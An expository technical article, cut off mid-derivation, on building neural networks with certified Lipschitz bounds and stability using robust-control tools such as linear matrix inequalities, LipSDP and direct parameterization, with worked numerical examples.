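# Neural networks with built-in Lipschitz and stability guarantees from robust control theory

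## Lipschitz bounds, stability and why they are hard to train for

A neural network computes its output by alternately multiplying by matrices of adjustable numbers, called weights, and applying a fixed scalar function, called the activation, to each entry of the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples, but it does not limit how the network behaves on other inputs. An imperceptible change to an image can therefore change a classifier's answer. A network that models a physical process can also grow without bound on a new input, and Manchester, Revay and Wang (2021) note in *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* that this is not uncommon even when the process is stable. Either fault can cause physical damage when the network controls a machine.

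Some researchers avoid these faults by building networks that keep a chosen limit on sensitivity, or a chosen form of stability, whatever values training gives the parameters. The mathematics comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs feedback systems to work despite uncertainty about the machine they control.

### Sensitivity

A number $\gamma$ is a Lipschitz bound for a function $f$ if the distance between two outputs never exceeds $\gamma$ times the distance between the two inputs:

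$$\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le \gamma\,\|a-b\| \quad\text{for all inputs } a \text{ and } b,$$

where the bars denote Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant of $f$ is the smallest $\gamma$ for which this holds. The function $f(x)=3x$ has Lipschitz constant 3, and 3, 5 and 100 are all valid Lipschitz bounds for it. If a network has a bound of 3, an attacker who moves the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, so a classifier whose top score leads by a wide enough margin keeps its answer. For a differentiable function the constant is the steepest slope anywhere, meaning the largest factor by which the derivative can stretch a small step.

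The constructions rely on one property of the activation. A scalar function $\sigma$ is slope-restricted if the line through any two points of its graph has a slope between 0 and 1:

$$0 \le \frac{\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)}{a-b} \le 1 .$$

ReLU, which returns zero for negative numbers and leaves positive numbers unchanged, satisfies this, and so does tanh. The sigmoid is well within the limit because its slope never exceeds 1/4, as Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020) note in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*.

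The lower limit of zero on the slope of $\sigma$ matters as much as the upper limit of one. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (Kuang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the difference $\sigma(3x)-\sigma(2x)$, where 3 and 2 stand in for the paper's general coefficients. Knowing only that the slope is at most one in magnitude gives a Lipschitz bound of 3 + 2 = 5. If the slope is also never negative, the bound drops to 3, because the two terms never move in opposite directions and the subtraction cannot add their slopes.

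### Stability

A network with memory is a state-space model, a pair of equations

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t,u_t), \qquad y_t=g(x_t,u_t),$$

in which $u_t$ is the input at step $t$, $y_t$ the output and $x_t$ the state, the list of numbers that carries whatever the model retains of the past. For a car, the state might hold position and speed, and the input might be the pedal. A recurrent neural network is a state-space model whose $f$ and $g$ consist of weights and activations.

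Informally, a model is stable if the effect of a disturbance dies out. A linear model $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$ is stable exactly when every eigenvalue of the matrix $A$ has magnitude below one. With a single state, $A=0.5$ halves a disturbance at each step, while $A=1.1$ multiplies it by more than 13,000 over 100 steps.

Nonlinear models need a stricter notion of stability than boundedness. The state of a standard recurrent network with sigmoid activations always stays bounded, because the sigmoid only takes values in a bounded interval. But Manchester and colleagues point out that such a network can still be chaotic, so that two nearly equal starting states lead to quite different predictions. The usual target is therefore contraction, which means that any two trajectories with the same input converge to each other exponentially.

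### The matrix algebra

A symmetric matrix $M$ is positive definite, in symbols $M \succ 0$, if $v^\top M v > 0$ for every nonzero vector $v$. It is positive semidefinite, $M \succeq 0$, if the product may also be zero. A 2×2 matrix is positive definite exactly when its upper-left entry and its determinant are both positive. So

$$\begin{bmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{bmatrix} \ \text{passes, with determinant } 3, \qquad \begin{bmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{bmatrix} \ \text{fails, with determinant } -3 .$$

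For the matrix that fails, the vector $v=(1,-1)$ gives $v^\top M v=-2$.

The Schur complement trades a quadratic condition for a linear condition on a larger matrix. If $R \succ 0$, then

$$\begin{bmatrix}P&Q\\Q^\top&R\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad P-QR^{-1}Q^\top\succeq 0 .$$

Take the one-weight function $f(x)=wx$. It satisfies the Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ when $w^2\le\gamma^2$, or $\gamma-w\,\gamma^{-1}w\ge 0$. By the Schur complement this is the same as

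$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma&w\\w&\gamma\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 ,$$

where $w$ no longer appears squared.

That last condition is a linear matrix inequality (LMI): the requirement that a symmetric matrix depending linearly on the unknowns be positive definite or semidefinite. Stability of a linear model leads to another LMI. The model is stable exactly when some $P\succ 0$ satisfies $P-A^\top PA\succ 0$, because $x^\top Px$ then acts as a kind of energy that shrinks at every step when there is no input. For example, with

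$$A=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad P=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0&6\end{bmatrix},\quad P-A^\top PA=\begin{bmatrix}0.75&-1\\-1&2\end{bmatrix},$$

the last matrix has determinant 0.5 and passes the test, so the model is stable.

Engineers like LMIs because their solutions form a convex set, so any point on the line between two solutions is also a solution. Software can therefore find the best solution overall, not just the best one nearby, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Minimizing a linear objective under an LMI is called a semidefinite program (SDP).

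### Obstacles to training with a guarantee

Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is intractable even for tiny architectures, so it is impractical to compute it after every training step and correct the weights when it exceeds the limit. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) proved that the computation is NP-hard for a two-layer ReLU network, so no algorithm does it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Each ReLU has slope 0 or 1, so the network's overall slope depends on which neurons are on, and $n$ neurons have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns. Scaman and Virmaux showed that searching for the worst pattern includes, as a special case, maximizing a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

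Approximating the Lipschitz constant is also hard in general. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, found that the constant is hard to approximate even to within a factor that grows almost linearly with the input dimension. Their result applies when distance is measured by the sum or the maximum of the entries' magnitudes instead of by Euclidean length. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, extended the NP-hardness of the two-layer problem to every $p$-norm and showed that approximation is also NP-hard for networks with three or more layers. Training with a guarantee therefore has to use an upper bound that may exceed the true constant.

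A cheap upper bound exists. A weight matrix can stretch a vector by at most its spectral norm, which is its largest singular value, and a slope-restricted activation does not stretch at all. The product of the layers' spectral norms is therefore a Lipschitz bound for the whole network. It can be very loose. Scaman and Virmaux trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on a task with two-dimensional inputs, where a grid search comes close to the true constant:

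| Layers | Product of norms | Grid search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.04 | 6.56 | 5 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 7.1 | 19 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 6.51 | 45 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 17.1 | 1,126 |

For AlexNet, an early image classifier, the product came to 36 million. The true value is unknown.

The product of the layers' norms equals the true Lipschitz constant only if the direction each layer stretches most lines up, after the activation, with the direction the next layer stretches most. In trained networks these directions tend not to line up, and the error multiplies with depth. Kuang and colleagues give an extreme example with two neurons, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$. The product of norms is a million, but $y$ is never negative, so $z$ is always zero and the true constant is 0.

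SDPs give tighter Lipschitz bounds because they use the slope restrictions of all neurons in one matrix inequality for the whole network. According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), they provide the least conservative bounds with a polynomial-time guarantee, but they scale much worse than the product of norms.

Kuang and colleagues doubt that the product is as loose as its reputation suggests. For a three-layer ReLU network that recognizes handwritten digits, they computed a product of 26.78, against 17.88 from an SDP-based method that ran for almost five minutes. They then reduced the product to 21.94 in 31 seconds by rescaling the neurons without changing the network's function. They also trained networks against the product directly and reported lower loss than SDP-based layers at most of the bounds they tested. So a bound that is loose on a network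 trained without constraints may not be loose on one trained to reduce it. But their training result depends on replacing the usual activation with a pair of cosine and sine functions, so it does not show that the product suffices for ReLU or tanh networks.

Even with a good Lipschitz bound, the set of permitted weights is not convex, so the reliable methods of convex optimization do not apply to it directly. For example, the two-weight network $f(x)=w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_0x)$ has Lipschitz constant $|w_0w_1|$. The weight pairs (4, 0.25) and (0.25, 4) both give a constant of 1, but their average, (2.125, 2.125), gives about 4.5.

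Stability has the same problem. Manchester and colleagues show this with the stable matrix $A$ from the example above and a second matrix that swaps its two states, so that 0.5 moves to the lower-right corner and 2 to the lower-left. Each matrix has a largest eigenvalue of 0.5 and is stable. Their average has 0.25 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two, which gives it an eigenvalue of 1.25 and makes it unstable. This is consistent with the convexity of LMIs, because the condition $P-A^\top PA\succ 0$ is linear in $P$ only when $A$ is fixed. Checking a finished model is therefore a convex problem, but training has to find $A$ as well as $P$, and the products of these unknowns make the search nonconvex.

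### Constrained training and its cost

The mildest remedy is a penalty term in the loss that grows with the weights. It lowers the Lipschitz constant indirectly but does not guarantee a particular value. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* (Gouk, Frank and colleagues, 2018) sets a maximum Lipschitz constant for each layer during training. This guarantees a bound for the whole network, but the bound is the product of the layers' limits, so it has the looseness just described.

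To enforce the tighter SDP-based bound, researchers first had to deal with products of unknowns in the inequality. If an auxiliary matrix $\Lambda$ multiplies a weight matrix $W$, one can treat $\Lambda W$ as a single unknown and recover $W$ afterwards. This change of variables turns the inequality into an LMI, and there are two standard ways to keep it satisfied during training. A projection method takes an ordinary training step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies the LMI. A barrier method adds a loss term that rises to infinity at the edge of the permitted set.

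Pauli and colleagues instead used alternating optimization and fixed the auxiliary matrix in advance, which makes the bound somewhat looser. Their method keeps two copies of the weights and repeats three steps. The first step uses gradient descent to improve the first copy's fit to the data. The second solves an SDP to find a second copy that is close to the first and satisfies the inequality. The third updates the Lagrange multipliers that push the two copies to agree. One version penalizes the Lipschitz bound in the objective, while the other lets the user set the bound and ensures that the second copy satisfies it at every iteration. Pauli and colleagues did not prove that the full method converges, because the loss of a neural network is not convex.

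The penalty version worked well on a small problem, classifying handwritten digits with 50 hidden neurons and images reduced to 14×14 pixels. The ordinary network reached 96.65% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound of 96.6. The penalty version, trained by alternating optimization, reached 96.45% with a bound of 8.74. A simple penalty on the weights gave a similar bound but only 90.58% accuracy.

This slowed training from 56 seconds to 2,566, and from 13 seconds to 531 on a toy problem with two inputs. *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks* (Revay, Wang and Manchester, 2020) summarized the slowdown as training times almost 50 times longer than for unconstrained networks. That ratio comes from one 2020 implementation and is weak evidence about today's solvers. Scaling is the more lasting problem, because the computation a general SDP solver needs grows roughly with the cube of the number of unknowns.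 Revay and colleagues described barrier terms and projections as a major bottleneck even for networks of 100 activations or fewer. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (Wang and Manchester, 2023) described them as still a bottleneck at about 1,000 neurons. Penalties are still used in small models. For example, *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) adds a Lipschitz term to the training objective.

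### The control-theoretic origin

The matrix inequalities are much older than their use in machine learning. Control theorists have long studied feedback loops that join a linear system to one simple nonlinearity, such as a valve that saturates. The classical form is the Lur'e problem of determining which nonlinear feedback laws keep a given linear system stable, and Kuang and colleagues trace the slope restriction back to it. The method replaces the nonlinearity with a quadratic inequality that its input and output always satisfy, then proves stability for everything that satisfies the inequality. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) credits the technique to Zames (1966), Yakubovich (1992) and Megretski and Rantzer (1997). Megretski and Rantzer's theory of integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities that hold for whole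 signals over time, largely unified the field. A neural network has the same structure as those loops, with weights as the linear part and activations as the simple nonlinearity. In *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) applied the method to neural networks. They observed that a Lipschitz bound is also a quadratic inequality on differences of inputs and outputs, combined it with the inequalities for the activations, and obtained an SDP whose solution bounds the Lipschitz constant of a trained network. A year later, Pauli and colleagues used that SDP in training, and Revay and colleagues removed the need for a solver by using a direct parameterization, a smooth map from unconstrained numbers to weights that always satisfy the inequality.

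## How activation slopes yield a matrix inequality for the whole network

Fazlyab and colleagues called their semidefinite program LipSDP. Most of the networks with built-in guarantees start from its matrix inequality.

### The constraint on one neuron

Feed a neuron two different numbers, $a$ and $b$. Write $\Delta v=a-b$ for the difference going in and $\Delta z=\sigma(a)-\sigma(b)$ for the difference coming out. The slope restriction puts the ratio $s=\Delta z/\Delta v$ between 0 and 1, so $s(1-s)\ge 0$. Multiplying by $\Delta v^2$ removes the fraction:

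$$\Delta z\,(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This quadratic constraint is called incremental because it concerns the difference between two evaluations. For ReLU at 3 and −1, $\Delta v=4$ and $\Delta z=3$, so the product is 3. The product is zero when the slope is exactly 0 or 1. Since the constraint doesn't contain $\sigma$, any result derived from it holds for ReLU, tanh and every other slope-restricted activation.

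### One hidden layer

Take the network $f(x)=W_1\,\sigma(W_0x+b_0)+b_1$ and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The biases cancel when one subtracts the two evaluations, which leaves

$$\Delta v=W_0\,\Delta x,\qquad \Delta y=W_1\,\Delta z .$$

Each hidden neuron satisfies its own constraint. Multiply the constraint of neuron $i$ by a positive number $\lambda_i$ and add them all. With the $\lambda_i$ on the diagonal of a matrix $\Lambda$, the multiplier, the sum is

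$$\Delta z^\top\Lambda\,(\Delta v-\Delta z)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The network has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ if $\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2$ is never negative. It is enough to find a $\Lambda$ for which

$$\gamma^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_1\Delta z\|^2\ \ge\ 2\,\Delta z^\top\Lambda\,(W_0\Delta x-\Delta z)\quad\text{for all vectors }\Delta x,\Delta z,$$

because the right-hand side is nonnegative for every pair of differences the network can produce. Moving everything to the left gives a quadratic expression in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$, which is nonnegative for all vectors exactly when

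$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma^2 I & -W_0^\top\Lambda\\ -\Lambda W_0 & 2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1\end{bmatrix}\succeq 0 .$$

After training, the weights are known. The unknowns $\gamma^2$ and $\Lambda$ enter the matrix inequality linearly, so it is a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and a solver can find the smallest $\gamma$ that satisfies it.

A solution always exists, as *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out. One choice that works is $\Lambda=\|W_1\|^2I$. The lower-right block is then at least $\|W_1\|^2I$, and the Schur complement shows that the LMI holds with $\gamma=\|W_0\|\,\|W_1\|$. That is the product of norms, so optimizing over $\Lambda$ can only improve on it. (The 2023 proof uses half this multiplier, which fails even for a single neuron with both weights equal to 1: the lower-right entry is then zero while the entries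 beside it are not.)

### Two neurons worked in full

Let the input weights be $(1,1)$ and the output weights $(1,-1)$, so that

$$f(x)=\sigma(x+b_1)-\sigma(x+b_2).$$

Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt2$, so multiplying their norms gives a bound of 2. This bound does not use the fact that the slopes are at least zero.

Now set $\Lambda=I$ in the LMI. The lower-right block is

$$2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1=\begin{bmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{bmatrix}-\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

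and the whole condition becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma^2&-1&-1\\-1&1&1\\-1&1&1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For $\gamma=1$ the matrix equals $vv^\top$ with $v=(1,-1,-1)$, so it is positive semidefinite. For any smaller $\gamma$ the vector $(1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ gives $\gamma^2-1<0$, and the test fails. Written out, the certificate for $\gamma=1$ is an identity that the reader can check by expanding:

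$$\Delta x^2-\Delta y^2=(\Delta x-\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2+2\Delta z_1(\Delta x-\Delta z_1)+2\Delta z_2(\Delta x-\Delta z_2).$$

The first term on the right is a square and the other two are the neurons' constraints. None can be negative, so $|\Delta y|\le|\Delta x|$.

With ReLU and unequal biases, the exact Lipschitz constant is 1. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has slope 1 between 0 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. With tanh, the constant is below 1 and approaches 1 as the biases move apart. It is about 0.93 for biases of 1 and −1.

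### Deeper networks

Further layers add further constraints to the sum. With two hidden layers and multipliers $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$, the same steps give

$$\begin{bmatrix}\gamma^2I&-W_0^\top\Lambda_1&0\\-\Lambda_1W_0&2\Lambda_1&-W_1^\top\Lambda_2\\0&-\Lambda_2W_1&2\Lambda_2-W_2^\top W_2\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

Each extra layer adds a block row to the matrix. Only blocks on or next to the diagonal are nonzero, because each layer takes its input directly from the layer before it. Fast solvers use this pattern, as do some training methods that need no solver.

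Fazlyab and colleagues also showed how to certify individual answers of a trained classifier. If the top score exceeds every other score by at least $\sqrt2\,\gamma\varepsilon$, no perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ or less changes the answer. The factor $\sqrt2$ is there because a perturbation can lower the top score while raising another. In the digit experiment of Pauli and colleagues, the penalty-trained network had a Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ of 8.74, so a lead of 1 certifies the answer against perturbations of length up to about 0.08. For the ordinary network, whose bound was 96.6, the same lead certifies the answer only up to about 0.007.

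### Why the multiplier must be diagonal

The 2019 paper allowed more multipliers than the diagonal ones. It also admitted terms that couple two neurons, on the grounds that all neurons apply the same function $\sigma$. The slope restriction does indeed hold for the line that joins neuron $i$'s point on the graph to neuron $j$'s point. But a Lipschitz certificate compares two evaluations of the network, so the coupled term needs a statement about increments:

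$$(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big[(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)-(\Delta z_i-\Delta z_j)\big]\ge0 .$$

This is false in general. Revay and colleagues found the error. Two neurons with the same activation usually start from different points on its graph, so equal changes in their inputs can produce unequal changes in their outputs. For example, when $x$ moves from 0 to 1 in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, both neurons' inputs rise by 1, but the first neuron's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at zero. The left-hand side of the inequality is then $1\cdot(0-1)=-1$.

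The consequence for the certificate is severe. For the same network, take the coupled multiplier

$$\Lambda=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

Then $\Lambda W_0=0$ and $2\Lambda-W_1^\top W_1=\Lambda\succeq0$, so the LMI holds for every $\gamma$, including zero. A bound of zero would imply that the function is constant, but it rises from 0 to 1. Pauli and colleagues found this failure with a tanh version, $\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5$, which stays within 0.0843 of the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The coupled LMI certified arbitrarily small Lipschitz bounds for this tanh function.

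Any nonzero off-diagonal entry $\lambda_{ij}$ can make the weighted sum negative. Suppose the input to neuron $i$ changes where ReLU has slope 1, the input to neuron $j$ changes where it has slope 0, and the other inputs stay fixed. The diagonal terms are then zero, and the off-diagonal entry contributes $\lambda_{ij}\,\Delta v_i\,\Delta v_j$, which can be negative because the increments can have either sign.

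Two of the three versions of LipSDP in the 2019 paper remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per neuron, as in the derivation above. LipSDP-Layer has one per layer, which makes it faster to compute but gives a looser bound. The paper's main comparison on handwritten digits used these two versions, so it still holds. The paper also reported that the coupled version's bound almost coincided with a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. This is no longer evidence of accuracy, because an invalid bound can fall below the true constant.

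The error persisted in later work. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) speeds up the computation with a multiplier that has a band of entries around the diagonal, which is sound only if the multiplier is diagonal. A review from July 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still refers to the faulty lemma for the set of multipliers. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) uses a diagonal multiplier and notes that this departs from the original theorem.

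### What the inequality leaves out

A solution of the LMI proves an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, but the true constant may be smaller, partly because the biases do not appear in the LMI. If the two neurons in the worked example have equal biases, the function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the LMI still gives a bound of 1.

The bound can also be loose because it must hold for every slope-restricted activation at once. The pair of neurons from Kuang and colleagues, $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x)$ and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y)$, has a true Lipschitz constant of zero. The LMI cannot give a bound below 1,000,000, because the bound must also hold for $\sigma(v)=v$, which turns the network into multiplication by −1,000,000. LipSDP is therefore no better than the product of norms on this example.

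The bound is also global, which means that it holds for all inputs, however far they lie from any realistic data. A local bound covers only a chosen region, such as a small ball around one image. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute local bounds by giving each neuron its own slope interval $[\alpha,\beta]$. The constraint on the neuron becomes

$$(\Delta z-\alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v-\Delta z)\ge0 .$$

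For instance, a ReLU whose input stays negative throughout the region has slope zero there and drops out of the calculation. The method works forward through the layers, using the bounds on earlier layers to narrow the intervals of later ones. As the region shrinks, the result approaches the norm of the network's derivative at the center, the best possible value. The advantage fades in large regions, where Kuang and colleagues note that this kind of propagation becomes uninformative.

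### Activations that sort

The standard LMI does not apply to activations that mix several neurons. MaxMin takes neurons in pairs and returns the larger value followed by the smaller, and GroupSort sorts groups of any size. Designers of Lipschitz networks like these functions because they only reorder their inputs, so they preserve the length of the gradient in training, whereas ReLU sets parts of it to zero. But they are not slope-restricted. If the pair $(0,1)$ changes to $(2,1)$, the output of MaxMin changes from $(1,0)$ to $(2,1)$, so the second output rises by 1 although the second input is unchanged.

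One workaround is to rewrite MaxMin with ReLUs, since $\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ and a similar formula gives the minimum. Pauli, Havens and colleagues (2024) showed in *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* that this makes the LipSDP bound too loose. For a single MaxMin, LipSDP gives $\gamma^2=2$, or $\gamma\approx1.41$, but the true constant is 1 because sorting never increases the distance between two vectors.

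For activations that sort their inputs within groups, two facts about sorting replace the slope constraint. Within each group, the norm of the output difference $\Delta z$ is at most that of the input difference $\Delta v$, so $\lambda\,(\|\Delta v\|^2-\|\Delta z\|^2)\ge0$ for any positive $\lambda$. Sorting also preserves the sum of the group, which gives quadratic equalities that the solver can add with any weight. The rest of the derivation is unchanged. Similar constraints cover the Householder activation, which reflects a vector when it lies on one side of a plane.

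The tests used digit classifiers with MaxMin activations. The sampled value in the table is the largest gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, so the true constant is at least that large:

| Layers | Units per layer | Sampled | New LMI | ReLU rewriting | Product of norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 20.98 | 22.59 | 23.92 | 23.46 |
| 5 | 64 | 232.21 | 386.81 | 623.4 | 520.73 |
| 8 | 64 | 257.63 | 722.34 | 1,683.7 | 1,241 |
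| 18 | 128 | 536.04 | 24,271 | not computed | 74,167 |

For the smallest network, an exhaustive search over sorting patterns gave an upper bound of 22.02, and the LMI bound was within 3% of that. The ReLU rewriting gave a looser bound than the simple product in every five- or eight-layer network for which Pauli, Havens and colleagues computed both, but a somewhat tighter one in three of the four two-layer networks they tested. At 18 layers, the new LMI bound was a third of the product bound but still 45 times the sampled value. Sampling may have missed the steepest inputs, so part of that gap may come from the sampled value being too low.

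### How far the certificate scales

In 2019, LipSDP-Neuron took about 5 seconds for a network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and 735 seconds for one with 3,000. Fazlyab and colleagues handled a 500-layer network with 50,000 neurons in 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds. Multiplying the bounds reintroduces some of the looseness that the LMI was meant to remove.

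Newer methods keep the layers connected. The ECLipsE algorithms of Xu and Sivaranjani replace the large LMI with a sequence of small problems, one per layer, and pass a matrix from each to the next. The computation grows linearly with depth. A faster variant has a closed-form solution at each layer and needs no SDP solver, but gives somewhat looser bounds. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* describes another method, which rewrites LipSDP in an equivalent form that first-order methods, which use only gradients, can solve.

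Feedback loops make the problem harder, because the certificate must cover the machine as well as the network. A full LMI for the loop grows with the total number of neurons. A small-gain test needs less computation. It checks that the network's Lipschitz bound times the machine's gain is below one, but it ignores how the two interact. As a compromise, *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) uses a scalable Lipschitz estimate inside a reduced LMI whose size depends only on the widths of the network's last two layers. The paper reports state-of-the-art bounds on how strongly large loops amplify differences between disturbances.

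The LMI can also certify a trained recurrent network if the input sequence has a fixed length, because unrolling the network over $N$ steps gives an ordinary network with $N$ layers that share their weights. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025) used this approach in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* for networks that predict the levels in a system of connected tanks. They counted the initial state as part of the input, so the bound also covers errors in that state, which matters for controllers that restart their model at every decision.

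Hamelbeck and Schiffer's bounds were about 1% above the largest sensitivity their search found for short sequences, and about 30% above it for long ones. Using known limits on the input to narrow the slope intervals helped only modestly. They also had to train their networks under a separate stability constraint, because an unstable recurrent network has a finite Lipschitz bound at each fixed length, but the bound can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

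## Direct parameterization: training without constraints

LipSDP checks a network whose weights are already fixed. Training under the same matrix inequality is harder because the set of permitted weights is not convex. A direct parameterization replaces the search over that set with a formula that produces only permitted weights.

### Convex, direct and complete

A parameterization is a differentiable map from a vector $\theta$ of $N$ trainable numbers to the weights of a model. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, call it convex if $\theta$ ranges over a convex set $\Theta$, and direct if $\theta$ can be any vector in $\mathbb{R}^N$. Neither kind makes the training loss convex. A guarantee requires that every permitted $\theta$ give a model with the desired property. A direct parameterization is also convex, since $\mathbb{R}^N$ is a convex set, but in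 practice "convex" usually refers to a set defined by an LMI, and an optimizer step can take $\theta$ outside that set.

The one-weight function $f(x)=wx$ has Lipschitz bound $\gamma$ when $|w|\le\gamma$. Training $w$ itself on the interval $[-\gamma,\gamma]$ is a convex parameterization. The formula $w=\gamma\tanh\theta$ is direct, since any real $\theta$ gives a permitted weight, but it never reaches $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$. The formula $w=\gamma\sin\theta$ is also complete, meaning that its outputs are exactly the weights that satisfy the matrix inequality, which here reduces to $|w|\le\gamma$.

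With a direct parameterization, every value of $\theta$ gives a network that has the property, so the weights never need correcting. With a penalty, by contrast, the optimizer can still finish at weights that lack the property. A projection method lets each training step leave the permitted set and then moves the weights back. Checking after training can only accept or reject the result.

Vanegas, Lensu and Ruiz (2026), in *A Novel Schur Decomposition-Based Weight Projection Method for Stable State-Space Neural-Network Architectures*, compared a penalty, a fast approximate projection and a direct parameterization for the state matrix of linear layers. Accuracy was similar in every test except the EMPS benchmark, where the penalty method had a normalized squared error of 25 and the others stayed below 0.005. The penalty also needs tuning, because a weak one can leave the model unstable and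 a strong one can shrink the state matrix to zero.

Projection is difficult because it requires finding the nearest stable matrix, and the stable matrices form a nonconvex set. An existing algorithm took about 17 minutes on 10×10 matrices, far too long to repeat at every training step. A fast version took less than a tenth of a millisecond, but on random 100×100 matrices numerical errors left eigenvalues well outside the stable range.

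### A stable scalar system

The smallest complete example is the model $x_{t+1}=ax_t$, which is stable when $|a|<1$. Write it with one number more than necessary, as $E\,x_{t+1}=F\,x_t$ with $E>0$, so that $a=F/E$. Now take any 2×2 matrix $X$ and a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, and form

$$H=\begin{bmatrix}h_{11}&h_{21}\\h_{21}&h_{22}\end{bmatrix}=X^\top X+\varepsilon I .$$

This matrix is positive definite whatever $X$ is, because $v^\top Hv=\|Xv\|^2+\varepsilon\|v\|^2$. Then read the model off its entries:

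$$P=h_{22},\qquad F=h_{21},\qquad E=\tfrac12(h_{11}+h_{22}),\qquad a=\frac FE=\frac{2h_{21}}{h_{11}+h_{22}} .$$

The number $P$ does not affect $a$. It belongs to the certificate, since $Px^2$ is the energy that shrinks at every step.

A positive definite matrix has a positive determinant, so $|h_{21}|<\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}}$. The geometric mean of two positive numbers never exceeds their average, so $\sqrt{h_{11}h_{22}}\le E$. Therefore $|F|<E$, which gives $|a|<1$.

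The map also reaches every stable $a$. Given $|a|<1$, choose

$$H=c\begin{bmatrix}1&a\\a&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which gives $E=c$, $F=ca$ and the desired ratio. The smaller eigenvalue of this $H$ is $c(1-|a|)$. If $c$ is large enough to make that at least $\varepsilon$, then $H-\varepsilon I$ is positive semidefinite and has a factorization $X^\top X$.

For a numerical case, let $\varepsilon=0.001$ and

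$$X=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\qquad X^\top X=\begin{bmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1.25\end{bmatrix}.$$

Then $E=1.126$, $F=0.5$ and $a=0.444$.

### How the gradient reaches the free parameters

Training adjusts $X$, although the loss depends on $a$. The chain rule connects them. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the weights $w$ with respect to $\theta$, the gradient for the free parameters is

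$$\nabla_\theta L=J^\top\,\nabla_w L .$$

Automatic differentiation software computes this product without special code. Fan, Yi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control* that the user can therefore train a stable model with an off-the-shelf optimizer.

Suppose the loss in the scalar example is $(a-0.9)^2$. At $a=0.444$ its derivative with respect to $a$ is −0.912. The derivatives of $a$ with respect to the four entries of $X$, read row by row, are 0.050, 0.691, 0.888 and −0.394. A gradient step of size 0.1 changes all four entries and raises $a$ to 0.569. A step of size 10 overshoots to $a=-0.185$, which fits badly, but the model is still stable. Applying the same step directly to $a$ would give $a=9.56$, and the state would grow almost tenfold at each time step.

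### Stable linear systems with many states

For a state vector, the condition $P-A^\top PA\succ0$ contains products of the unknowns $P$ and $A$. Manchester and colleagues remove them with the same redundant form, $E\,x_{t+1}=F\,x_t$, where $E$ and $F$ are now matrices and $A=E^{-1}F$. The condition becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-P&F\\F^\top&P\end{bmatrix}\succ0 ,$$

which is linear in $E$, $F$ and $P$. To check that it implies stability, multiply the matrix from both sides by the vector $(x_{t+1},-x_t)$. The result is

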